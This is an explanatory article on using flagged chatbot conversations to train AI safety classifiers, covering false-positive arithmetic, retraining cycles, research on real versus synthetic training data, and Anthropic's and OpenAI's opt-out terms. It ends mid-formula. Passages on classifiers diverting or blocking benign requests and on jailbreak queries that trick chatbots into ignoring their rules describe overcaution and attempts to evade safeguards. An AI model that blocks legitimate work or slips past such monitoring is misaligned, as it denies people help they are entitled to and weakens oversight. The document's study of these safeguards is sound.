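# Flagged user conversations as training data for safety classifiers

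## How does a flagged conversation become training data?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation for how likely it is to break a stated rule. AI companies run classifiers alongside their chatbots to catch uses that their policies forbid, such as getting help with weapons, malware or child abuse. If the score passes a set threshold, the classifier flags the conversation. Some companies then use flagged conversations to train the next version of the classifier. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it may use consumer chats flagged for safety review in "training models for use by our Safeguards team", the group that enforces its rules.

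A service uses a classifier's flags both to enforce its rules and to select training data for the next classifier. The classifier's mistakes therefore affect both the people whose conversations it flags and the classifier that replaces it.

### What a classifier reads

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a classifier. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text and label each one "violating" or "harmless" according to a written policy. Training then adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. The model isn't shown the policy during training, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The people who choose and label the examples therefore strongly influence the rule the model learns.

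OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also built models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it, so they don't need retraining when the policy changes. These models are slower and cost more to run. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform them, which is one reason labelled conversations remain useful.

Many classifiers are themselves language models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of Claude models that run at the same time and each check for a different kind of harm, some given only instructions and others trained for the task. A linear probe requires less computation because it applies a small formula to numbers the chatbot already computes while writing a reply.

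Classifiers can check a conversation at several points. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, replies and uploaded files among the things its automated tools check. Because a reply can look innocent without its prompt, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate checks on prompts and replies with a classifier that evaluates each reply together with its prompt as the chatbot produces the reply. Anthropic says it also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose behaviour looks harmful only in aggregate.

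Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so developers often use two classifiers in sequence. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a larger, more accurate one. Many wrong flags from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag only sends the exchange to the larger one and doesn't trigger a refusal. OpenAI uses a similar sequence for biology and self-harm.

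### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and 1,000 of them violate its rules. The base rate, the share of conversations that violate the rules, is 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier, at its chosen threshold, flags 80% of the violating conversations and 0.5% of the harmless ones. These invented round numbers give the following result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
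|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

The 4,995 harmless conversations that the classifier flags are false positives, and the 200 violating ones it misses are false negatives. Recall is the share of violating conversations that the classifier flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are violating, here 800 out of 5,795, or about 14%.

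It is easy to read a false positive rate of 0.5% as meaning that one flag in 200 is wrong. The rate has a different denominator: it is the share of *harmless conversations* that get a flag. The share of *flags* that are wrong is 86%. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the relation is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.004995) ≈ 0.14.

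Harmless conversations outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce far more false flags than correct ones. If every conversation comes from a different person, about six in seven of the flagged people did nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. The classifier labels 99.5% of conversations correctly, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

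Real base rates can be lower still. Markov, Zhang and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2023). At that base rate, the classifier in the example would have a precision of about 6%.

A higher threshold flags fewer harmless conversations but misses more violating ones. In the example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.08% for half the flags to be correct, with recall still at 80%.

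Companies make this choice very differently depending on the harm. In early tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that their system would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real conversations from a deployed service, or 500 per million, compared with 5,795 per million in the example. Precision can still be low at this rate. The system screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and if 50 conversations in a million were real attempts to get such help, at most a tenth of its flags could be right.

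When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it instead set the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry broadly, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests. It reported that these classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic reduced false positives for Fable 5.1 but still accepted that the classifiers would block some benign uses.

### What a flag sets off

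The mildest consequences of a flag are automatic. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it may stop the user from sharing the chat. Anthropic can add instructions to the chatbot's prompt that steer the answer away from harm, or stop the answer. Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a less capable model, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch.

A flag can also lead to human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss what the person meant. The reviewers may dismiss the case, escalate it or find grounds for a ban. If they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

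Flagged text may also stay on file longer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies to organisations that previously had a no-storage agreement. Under it, the company deletes prompts to and replies from its most capable models after 30 days, with exceptions for flagged material and legal duties.

### The retraining cycle

The cycle has six steps: score, flag, store, label, retrain and deploy. In the example, scoring and flagging reduce a million conversations to 5,795. The company then stores these and may store more than the passage that raised the score. When Anthropic uses a chat to improve its models, the data include the entire related conversation, so one flagged message can add the surrounding messages to the training data.

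Labelling is the step on which the rest depends, because a flag is only the old classifier's guess. The verdict can come from several places:

- **Staff.** OpenAI's reviewers already sort flagged cases into violations and false alarms for enforcement, and a developer could reuse such verdicts as labels. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, gives human reviewers the job of auditing the automated systems and deciding edge cases.
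- **Contractors.** Markov and colleagues used external annotators, whose work OpenAI's own auditors checked.
- **Another model.** OpenAI trained a model called Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. A model of this kind can label far more text than people can read, though it may also copy the experts' mistakes.
- **Users.** People can report a chat that someone has shared with them, which may bring in violations that the classifier missed. Few private conversations will ever come to light this way.
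- **Appeals.** A successful appeal shows that an earlier verdict was wrong.

Appeals correct only a small part of the record. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025. About 3% of appeals succeeded, and there was one reversal for about every 850 bans. Neither figure measures the classifiers' error rate, because most banned users did not appeal and Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from a country it does not serve. Users whose harmless questions were only sent to a weaker model have no ban to appeal.

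The quality of the next classifier depends heavily on how the labellers handle the 4,995 false positives. If they label them correctly, the company gains thousands of harmless conversations that resemble violations closely enough for the old classifier to have flagged them, which makes them useful examples of the boundary between the two. If the company skips this labelling and assumes every flag is correct, the same conversations enter the training set as violations, and training pushes the new classifier to repeat the old one's errors.

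The developer then trains a new version of the classifier, usually on a mixture of old and new examples, and tests it. Flagged conversations are only one possible source of those examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a full update. Staff first rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses in detail and asked experts for comments, then produced new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still flagged harmful requests and research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company does not mention using flagged conversations in the new data, so a large drop in false positives may be possible without them.

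Before a new classifier takes over, the developer can run it on live traffic and record what it would have flagged, without acting on the results. Cunningham and colleagues used such a "shadow deployment" to measure their 0.05% flag rate. Once the developer switches the new classifier on, the conversations it flags become the next candidates for training data.

### Training the classifier and training the chatbot

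"Training on your conversations" can mean training a safety classifier, which outputs a score or a verdict and which users normally never talk to, or training the chatbot that replies to everyone. Anthropic's rules for consumers separate the two. Anthropic may train on chats if the user has allowed their use for improving Claude, or if the chats were flagged for safety, in which case the training is tied to detecting violations and enforcing its policy. Anthropic now also retains data from business customers of its most capable models, and has ruled out using that data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety.

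The separation is less strict elsewhere. Anthropic lists conversations flagged for policy violations as a source of training data in its general notice on model training. It treats building safety tools and making the chatbot "helpful and safe" as separate stages, but reserves the right to use the same material in more than one stage. A flagged conversation can also influence the chatbot's behaviour indirectly, even if its text is used only to train a classifier. When Anthropic's detection systems find a problem, its enforcement team can work with the people who train Claude, for instance on the reward models that grade Claude's answers during training.

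Training a classifier on flagged conversations creates three problems. First, the training set lacks the 200 violations that the old classifier missed, unless someone finds them by other means, so the new classifier learns from a biased sample. Second, errors in the flags or labels can carry over from one version to the next. Third, reviewers may read users' conversations and a trained model may retain parts of them, though most of the users in the example broke no rule.

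## Why train on real conversations at all?

A developer could avoid using its customers' conversations by training the classifier on other text, such as already labelled social media posts or prompts written by staff or a language model. The case against this is mostly empirical, because classifiers trained on other text have often done much worse on users' conversations after deployment.

Markov and colleagues gave the fullest public account of the problem in 2022, when they described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. It was a small GPT model that scored text for eight categories of sexual, hateful, violent, harassing or self-harm content. The work predates ChatGPT and its models are long out of date, but it reports experiments on a company's own traffic, which outside researchers can't run.

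### How OpenAI chose what to label

OpenAI began with a large random sample of production data (real text from its deployed services). It masked details that might identify a person and scored each text with its latest classifier. According to the paper, the company had consent from the customers concerned and let them opt out.

People could label only a small part of the traffic, so three parallel streams selected samples for them. The first picked at random, so that part of the training set had the same mix as the traffic. The second picked from samples that scored above a threshold in some category, which in effect meant sampling flagged text. The third picked the samples the classifier scored closest to 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. Using a model's own scores to choose what to label next is called active learning.

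Flagged conversations are attractive as training data because violations are much more common among them. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a random draw of 2,000 would contain about two violations, while 2,000 drawn from the flagged conversations would contain about 276. But sampling by score skews the training set, which is one reason to keep a stream of randomly sampled conversations too.

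OpenAI tested active learning against random selection by running the same training process once with each. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the team trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 production samples, selected about 2,000 of them for labelling and added these to the training set.

About 40% of the actively selected samples were undesired, against 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the active selection and 0.03% of the random one, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 instead of fewer than one. When OpenAI tested the classifiers on about 5,500 production samples, active learning had also improved them more than random sampling in every category. The experiment doesn't separate the three streams, so it can't show how much of the gain came from high-scoring text and how much from uncertain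 text.

With so few undesired samples, the rate of agreement between annotators and auditors is as misleading as overall accuracy. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired, to catch false positives, and ten that the model gave a probability above 50% of being undesired, to catch missed violations. They scored the annotators by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are.

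The team also used models to find bad labels. They split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a random portion of the samples where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the labels they checked were wrong, annotators relabelled all the samples with a mismatch.

### What the real samples added

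In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained a classifier on each of three training sets and tested each classifier on production traffic. The first set had about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and the web. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third contained all of these plus 60,000 labelled production samples.

The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. A score of 1 means the classifier ranks every undesired sample above every harmless one. A classifier that scores text at random gets roughly the proportion of samples that are undesired. Unlike overall accuracy, the measure does not count harmless samples that the classifier correctly ignores.

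| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |

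The self-harm result is the most dramatic and probably the least reliable. Self-harm made up 0.09% of OpenAI's random samples, so a random test set of 5,500 would contain about five cases. Unless OpenAI added more self-harm cases to the test set, the result depends on very few conversations. The improvement across all eight categories is better evidence.

The design also can't show how much of the gain came from simply having more labelled data, because no version added another 60,000 examples of a different kind. More data probably isn't the main explanation for the gain on self-harm, since the 69,000 synthetic examples had raised that score by only 0.023.

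Real text helped even without labels. In a variant of the experiment, OpenAI gave the classifier 100,000 unlabelled production samples and trained it to represent public and production text so similarly that a second network could not tell them apart. With public labels only, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. So some of the original shortfall arose because the classifier had not been trained on the kind of text customers sent. Once the training set contained labelled production samples, the same technique added only 0.011.

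OpenAI also used synthetic examples. It generated text with GPT-3 to start categories that had almost no data, and it used templates to correct particular mistakes. An earlier classifier had marked "black women" as hateful, so the team wrote negative sentences about demographic groups and matching sentences about objects such as blankets. The contrast taught the classifier that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful by itself.

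Adding synthetic examples in bulk to the training set made Markov and colleagues' classifier worse. They generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones, and counted an example as undesired if its prompt had asked for undesired text. They suspected that wrong labels caused the harm, and noted that studies with better results had mostly started with very little real data. The examples also came from GPT-3, which is a poor guide to what current models can write, and some newer classifiers train almost entirely on generated text.

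### Why other text transfers badly

Some of the mismatch between public datasets and real traffic is in length and format. OpenAI's production samples were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets, many of which came from Twitter or Wikipedia. Customers also often placed worked examples before the actual request. A classifier trained on short posts can learn shortcuts that fail on other text. One OpenAI classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, apparently because so many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

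Public datasets may also be labelled under different rules from a company's own. OpenAI compared its classifier with Perspective API, an older tool for moderating online comments. OpenAI's classifier did better on text labelled under OpenAI's rules, while Perspective did better on a set of comments published by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. A company can fix this mismatch without real conversations by relabelling public text under its own policy.

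Differences in style are harder to fix by relabelling. People on social media mostly state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a harmful request can look polite. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *ToxicChat*, using 10,166 real queries to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, of which about 7% were toxic. The researchers trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on held-out queries from ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat reached an F1 of 72.1 out of 100. The best of six older datasets gave 51.6, and all six combined gave 42.7. The best older dataset was a collection of abuse in conversations with AI systems, which fits the idea that style matters.

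OpenAI's moderation service found only 11.7% of the toxic queries in Lin and colleagues' ToxicChat dataset. This is partly because they defined toxicity differently from OpenAI. Even so, the result suggests that training on one service's real conversations doesn't guarantee good results on another's.

Real traffic also contains misuse that nobody thought to put in a dataset. While labelling, Lin and colleagues noticed queries that tried to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules, often surrounded by harmless-looking text. The classifier trained on the six older datasets combined caught 5% of these "jailbreaks", while the one trained on ToxicChat caught 84%.

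*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, finds gaps in the safety classifier it sells to other businesses. It learns of them partly from customers, for instance when a bank sees requests for help with gambling that the classifier let through. Such requests look like ordinary text, so a filter for suspicious phrasing won't catch them. Sangfor also measures how far each live conversation is from everything in the training set. When at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, staff check whether the cluster reflects a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use or noise.

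### Does the gap persist?

Training on real conversations improves a classifier, at least when the test consists of real chats, and even a small amount of real data seems to help a lot. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained an open safety classifier on 86,759 items, most of them synthetic. Only 1,888 were prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations. Leaving out this 2% lowered F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, which consists of real chats, but by only 0.2 points on WildGuard's own synthetic test of harmful prompts.

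The labels for those 1,888 prompts came from OpenAI's moderation service, so the researchers were in effect training on another classifier's flags. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did this more directly in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. They collected a million real conversations, of which the same service flagged 54,427, and took the top 1,000 flagged messages in each of five categories. They added 1,000 normal messages, had GPT-4 explain each verdict, and trained a version of Vicuna on these examples and some general conversations. The model's F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.65 on a test built from messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's service had missed.

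The new classifier caught some violations that the old one hadn't, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on flags. But the test had only about 110 messages, and GPT-4's explanations may account for much of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on synthetic prompts.

Two later comparisons suggest that how well the training data matches the test data matters more than whether it is real. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained multilingual classifiers on translations of WildGuard's data, on real chats, or on both. On a test made from WildGuard's data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on real chats scored 65, while the one trained on translations scored 85. On two other groups of tests, the model trained on real chats did as well or slightly better. Combining the data changed the averages by less than two points, with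 the largest benefit on ToxicChat. The unsafe real chats were mostly sexual, while WildGuard's data had more about crime and hate, so a classifier trained only on real traffic may have few examples of rarer harms to learn from.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of three datasets. The table gives F1 for each combination of training and test data.

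| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuard | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

The version trained on real chats leads by more than 13 points when tested on real chats, even though ToxicChat supplies only about 5,000 training examples. It comes last on the other two tests. Each dataset has its own labelling rules, so some of the lead on ToxicChat must come from learning what its annotators counted as toxic. A company that will run its classifier on real users' chats under one policy wants it to learn both what those chats look like and how the policy labels them, and labelled production data provides both.

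Developers increasingly use small numbers of real conversations to guide much larger amounts of generated text. *Libra* (2025) trained a Chinese classifier first on about 240,000 synthetic examples and then on about 18,000 real harmful queries. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) generated its training prompts but found that such prompts tend to "look too clean", so it used existing prompts, some from real chats, as guides to length and tone. Once Sangfor has at least 30 examples of a new threat, it uses them to generate about 4,000 more. Ming and colleagues report that retraining this way raised the share of harmful gambling requests the classifier caught from 43% to 99%, on a test drawn mainly from live traffic.

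There is evidence that real examples aren't always necessary. *BARRED* (2026) reports that classifiers trained only on generated data beat both specialised safety classifiers and much larger general models. In *Baszta* (2026), removing the synthetic data lowered a Polish classifier's performance by 16.2 points on text unlike its training set. The paper attributes this to the synthetic prompts matching the style of the test, an advantage real conversations usually have.

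Real text is harder to replace in testing than in training. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, on synthetic conversations and then on a mixture of human-written attacks and harmless real chats. The chance that it scored a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one fell from 99.6% to about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would have missed this drop.

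Public chat collections are an imperfect substitute for a company's own traffic. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a site that people use to probe and compare models. Adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in these sessions, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026). The collections also differ in how often user messages contain toxic content, from 2.9% in the newer *ShareChat* (2025) to about 6% in WildChat.

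## What do AI companies do with flagged conversations, and can users refuse?

A company can train on its users' conversations only if its terms allow it. Users on Anthropic's consumer plans can opt out of training on their ordinary chats, but not on chats the company has flagged. OpenAI promises not to train on new chats once a user opts out, and it lists no exception for flagged chats alongside that promise. Both companies give business customers stronger protection.

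### What Anthropic does with a flagged chat

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it train on consumer chats unless the user turns this off in the settings. Even then, Anthropic states that it "will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" in two cases. The first is when users report a chat, for instance through the feedback buttons. The second is when a chat is "flagged for safety review", and Anthropic may use these chats to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same exceptions in the versions that took effect in January and July 2026. It has since logged a version dated September 10, which kept the exceptions and mainly changed the terms for people in Korea.

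Safety research is a broader purpose than the detection and enforcement that Anthropic mentions on its help page about training. For example, a study of how chatbots respond to manipulative users would fit the policy's wording even if it never improved a classifier. In the policy, Anthropic also reserves the right to train internal "generative models" for trust and safety on flagged text. It doesn't explain there what these models are for, but they could, for instance, write synthetic examples of violations.

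Before this training, Anthropic separates the text from the user's ID, but it can relink them if it needs to enforce its rules against that user. The separation also doesn't remove names or addresses typed into the chat.

Anthropic says its employees can't open consumer chats by default. They can if the user shares a chat as feedback or if enforcing the usage policy requires a review, in which case only designated trust and safety staff may look, on a need-to-know basis. This covers who can read a chat for enforcement, but not who reads a flagged chat to label it for training.

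Storage times differ widely, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*:

| What Anthropic stores from consumer plans | How long |
|---|---|
| A chat the user has deleted | Up to 30 days |
| A chat the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| A chat flagged as a violation | Up to 2 years |
| The safety scores of a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Feedback and the data that go with it | 5 years |

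The scores can therefore outlast the conversation by five years. If the flag was a false positive, Anthropic may still have the scores after deleting the text that would show they were wrong.

Deleting a flagged chat may not remove it. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats in future training, but it makes this promise when explaining the ordinary training setting. It states no exception for deleted chats when it gives the two-year period for flagged ones, and it reserves the right to keep any chat "as necessary to combat violations". Deletion also can't remove a chat from a model Anthropic has already trained or a training run in progress.

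Incognito chats, which don't appear in the user's history, are a less clear case. Anthropic states in *Use incognito chats* that "Incognito chats are not used for training," but doesn't mention flags there. On a page for business customers, Anthropic says it deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them as violations, so a flag can at least prolong storage for those customers. It is hard to tell from these statements whether a flagged incognito chat on a consumer plan can become training data.

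### How the exception outlived the old default

Anthropic once presented itself as a company that didn't train on its users' chats. In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), effective that May, it promised not to do so except with chats flagged for review, chats the user had reported, and chats from users who had opted in. Flagging was the only exception that didn't depend on a user's decision to share. A help page for people who wanted to opt out repeated the list, and Anthropic offered them no way to refuse the use of flagged chats.

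On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would change its default and train on consumer chats unless users declined. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) describes the pop-up shown to existing users, which had a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude" that they had to turn off to refuse. Anthropic first gave them until September 28 to choose, then extended the deadline to October 8. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

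Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, pointed out that Anthropic could still use flagged chats after a user opted out, and that other major AI providers already trained on chats by default. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms.

Little has changed since 2024 for someone who turns the switch off. Anthropic can still train on that person's flagged and reported chats but not on the rest. However, its wording went from "may use or analyze" flagged chats in 2024 to "will use" them by January 2026, and it added safety research to the original purposes of detection and enforcement.

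In July 2026 Anthropic also widened its description of the flagged text it uses to train safety models. The January version covered text "potentially violating our Usage Policy", and the July version adds "harmful content" and possible breaches of Anthropic's other policies. A chat can contain harmful content even if the user did nothing wrong, for example when someone pastes in a threat they received and asks what to do.

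Anthropic has narrowed one of its storage rules since 2024 and expanded another. Under the 2024 wording, it kept safety scores from all its products for seven years, but it now ties that period to flagged chats. The two-year period for flagged text applied only to consumer and test services in 2024 and now also covers business customers.

A user who relies on Anthropic's summaries could easily miss the exception for flagged chats. Anthropic told users in its main announcement of the new default, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), that they were "always in control" of the setting and of whether it used their data in this way. The announcement itself didn't mention flagged chats. MacRumors wrote that unchecking the switch "will disallow the use of chats", which is true only of chats that Anthropic doesn't flag.

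Later summaries have the same gap. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic's summary of its July 2026 changes, tells users that they can control whether the company uses their conversations to improve its models. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* tells them that they "maintain full control" and then, a few lines later, lists flagged chats separately from those that users have chosen to share. Anthropic does disclose the exception, but mostly after the reassurance, so users who stop reading there may miss it.

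### What OpenAI promises, and what it leaves open

OpenAI also trains on consumer chats by default and lets users opt out. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, the company writes, "Once you opt out, new conversations will not be used to train our models." It also promises not to train on Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history.

OpenAI names one exception to the opt-out in a newer version of its help centre page. If users who have opted out rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Neither the newer version nor the older one mentions flagged chats.

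Taken literally, the promise rules out training a safety classifier on anything a user writes after opting out, since a classifier is one of OpenAI's models. But the explanation around it is about ChatGPT and the other products people use directly, and OpenAI doesn't specify there whether the promise covers safety classifiers, so "our models" could mean only those products.

The promise also covers only new conversations, so it doesn't protect a chat that OpenAI flagged before the user opted out. It applies only to training and doesn't stop OpenAI's reviewers from reading a flagged chat to enforce the rules.

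### Business customers get different terms

Both companies use the opposite default for business customers. Anthropic says it won't train on their chats or coding sessions unless they join a programme for sharing them, opt in some other way or report material themselves. The business version of Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists no exception for flagged chats, though the consumer version does. OpenAI doesn't train on business data unless the customer opts in.

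| | Ordinary chats | Flagged chats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers | Trains unless the user opts out | May train even if the user opts out |
| Anthropic, businesses | Doesn't train unless the customer opts in | No exception listed |
| OpenAI, consumers | May train unless the user opts out | No exception listed |
| OpenAI, businesses | Doesn't train unless the customer opts in | No exception listed |

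The protection applies more to training than to storage. Anthropic keeps businesses' flagged chats for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, the same limits as for consumers. This is in addition to the 30-day storage it introduced for its most capable models in June 2026.

### Should users be able to refuse?

The main argument for Anthropic's exception is that people who misuse a chatbot could otherwise opt out of helping the company catch them. In the example of a million conversations, the classifier flags 800 violating conversations and 4,995 harmless ones. If 40% of both rule-breakers and other users opted out, and the company respected their choice, it would lose 320 of the violating conversations and 1,998 of the harmless ones. But people who plan to break the rules have more reason to opt out. If 90% of them did, the company would have only 80 violating conversations to train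 on.

If a user opted out of training, the classifier could still flag their conversations, and the company could review them and ban the user. But a ban stops only that account, while retraining the classifier on the flagged conversation can help it recognise the same trick when someone else tries it. The argument for training on flagged conversations despite an opt-out is therefore most convincing for new kinds of misuse, which a developer may first discover in real traffic. It is weaker for harms that staff already understand well enough to write their own examples, as Anthropic's staff did when they updated the biology classifier for Fable 5.

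A second argument is that everyone benefits from a better classifier, including people who refuse to contribute to it, so in fairness perhaps nobody should be able to refuse. But this would apply equally to chats that nobody has flagged. Anthropic told users in 2025 that sharing their ordinary chats would make its detection systems more accurate, and it still lets them refuse. If usefulness for safety doesn't override a refusal for ordinary chats, something about the flag itself has to justify treating flagged chats differently.

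A company can probably use a conversation that actually breaks its rules, even if the user refuses. The user accepted those rules and has a weak complaint if the company uses the breach to prevent others like it. In the example, though, this reasoning applies to only 800 of the 5,795 flagged conversations. The people behind the other 4,995 did nothing to lose their right to refuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

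Outsiders can't tell how many real flags are wrong. Anthropic reports that in the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with 3% in the previous six months. Appeals against bans are weak evidence of how precise the flags are, but they show that some mistakes go uncorrected until a user complains, and users can't complain about flags they never learn of.

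Defenders of the exception can answer that people whose harmless conversations were flagged gain the most from correctly labelled training data. If the classifier flags a nurse who asks about fatal drug doses, training on that conversation makes the next version less likely to flag nurses. This is a good reason to want the conversation, but the company could also explain it to the nurse when asking for permission, and many people in that position would presumably agree.

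A company could instead label flagged conversations first and let users opt out only those it finds harmless. If 40% of users opted out, it would keep all 800 violating conversations and 2,997 of the harmless ones, still a large supply of borderline examples. However, a person or model would have to label every flagged conversation before training, and some labels would be wrong. The people who opt out may also differ from those who don't. If nurses opted out more often, the classifier would keep flagging them. Even so, this approach would address the worry about misusers opting out without overriding nearly 2,000 refusals from people who had broken no rule. Anthropic's terms don't distinguish between correct and mistaken flags.

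The terms for businesses further weaken the case for the exception. Employees can misuse a chatbot too, yet Anthropic lists no exception for their flagged chats. There are reasons to treat businesses differently, since their data often belong to their clients and many have staff who watch for misuse. Consumer chats may also supply enough examples to train the classifiers without business data. But if Anthropic can protect business users without training on their flagged chats, it is harder to argue that safety requires overriding every consumer's refusal.

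Another objection is that the company alone decides how much the exception covers. The weapons classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of conversations, while the broader classifiers for Fable 5 fired in up to 5% of sessions. Anthropic doesn't say whether every such intervention counts as a flag "for safety review". If it does, the exception could grow about a hundredfold without any change to the privacy policy. The list of banned uses is also long, and includes erotic chats, misleading health information, encouragement of eating disorders, plagiarism and sustained cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Several are close to subjects that people would discuss only with a chatbot.

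The company has some reason to restrain itself, because false flags annoy paying customers. It may also need to change a threshold quickly when a new kind of misuse appears, and asking users' permission each time would be impractical. The company could much more easily publish the number of flagged conversations used for training and the share that turned out to be harmless. Anthropic already publishes counts of bans, appeals and child safety reports every six months.

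Telling individual users that they were flagged is harder, because someone who learns which message raised a flag can rephrase it and try again. That is a reason to keep quiet during an investigation, but a much weaker one once reviewers have decided that the conversation was harmless. The company could then admit the mistake to the user and ask permission to keep the conversation for training.

None of this would help the people users write about. Someone who fears a former partner might paste in the partner's messages and ask whether they are threatening. If the classifier flags the chat, those messages can become training data, even though the partner never agreed to any terms. Anthropic's July 2026 policy makes users responsible for having the rights or permission to provide what they upload, but few people will think about that when they are frightened.

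People without an account can ask Anthropic for a copy of their data, request its deletion or object to its use, depending on where they live. Anthropic warns that these rights are limited and that it may decline a request for a lawful reason. The larger obstacle is that the former partner has no way of knowing the chat exists. A better opt-out for the user wouldn't help, because the user can't consent on someone else's behalf. Removing names and other identifying details before anyone reads or trains on the text would better protect the people it mentions.

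## What does a training set built from past flags leave out?

A classifier trained only on flagged conversations learns from the violations that an earlier classifier caught. In the example of a million conversations, the training set includes the 800 violations that were flagged and leaves out the 200 that the earlier classifier missed.

If the violations the old classifier missed have something in common, such as a rare language or a new way of disguising a request, the new classifier would have few examples of the violations its predecessor was worst at catching. The omission would matter much less if the old classifier missed violations at random, because the 800 would then be representative of the full 1,000.

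### What the developer wants to know

Let *X* be the text of a conversation and *Y* its correct label, with 1 for violating and 0 for harmless. Let *F* be 1 if the old classifier flagged the conversation and 0 if it didn't. The developer wants the new classifier to estimate

P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

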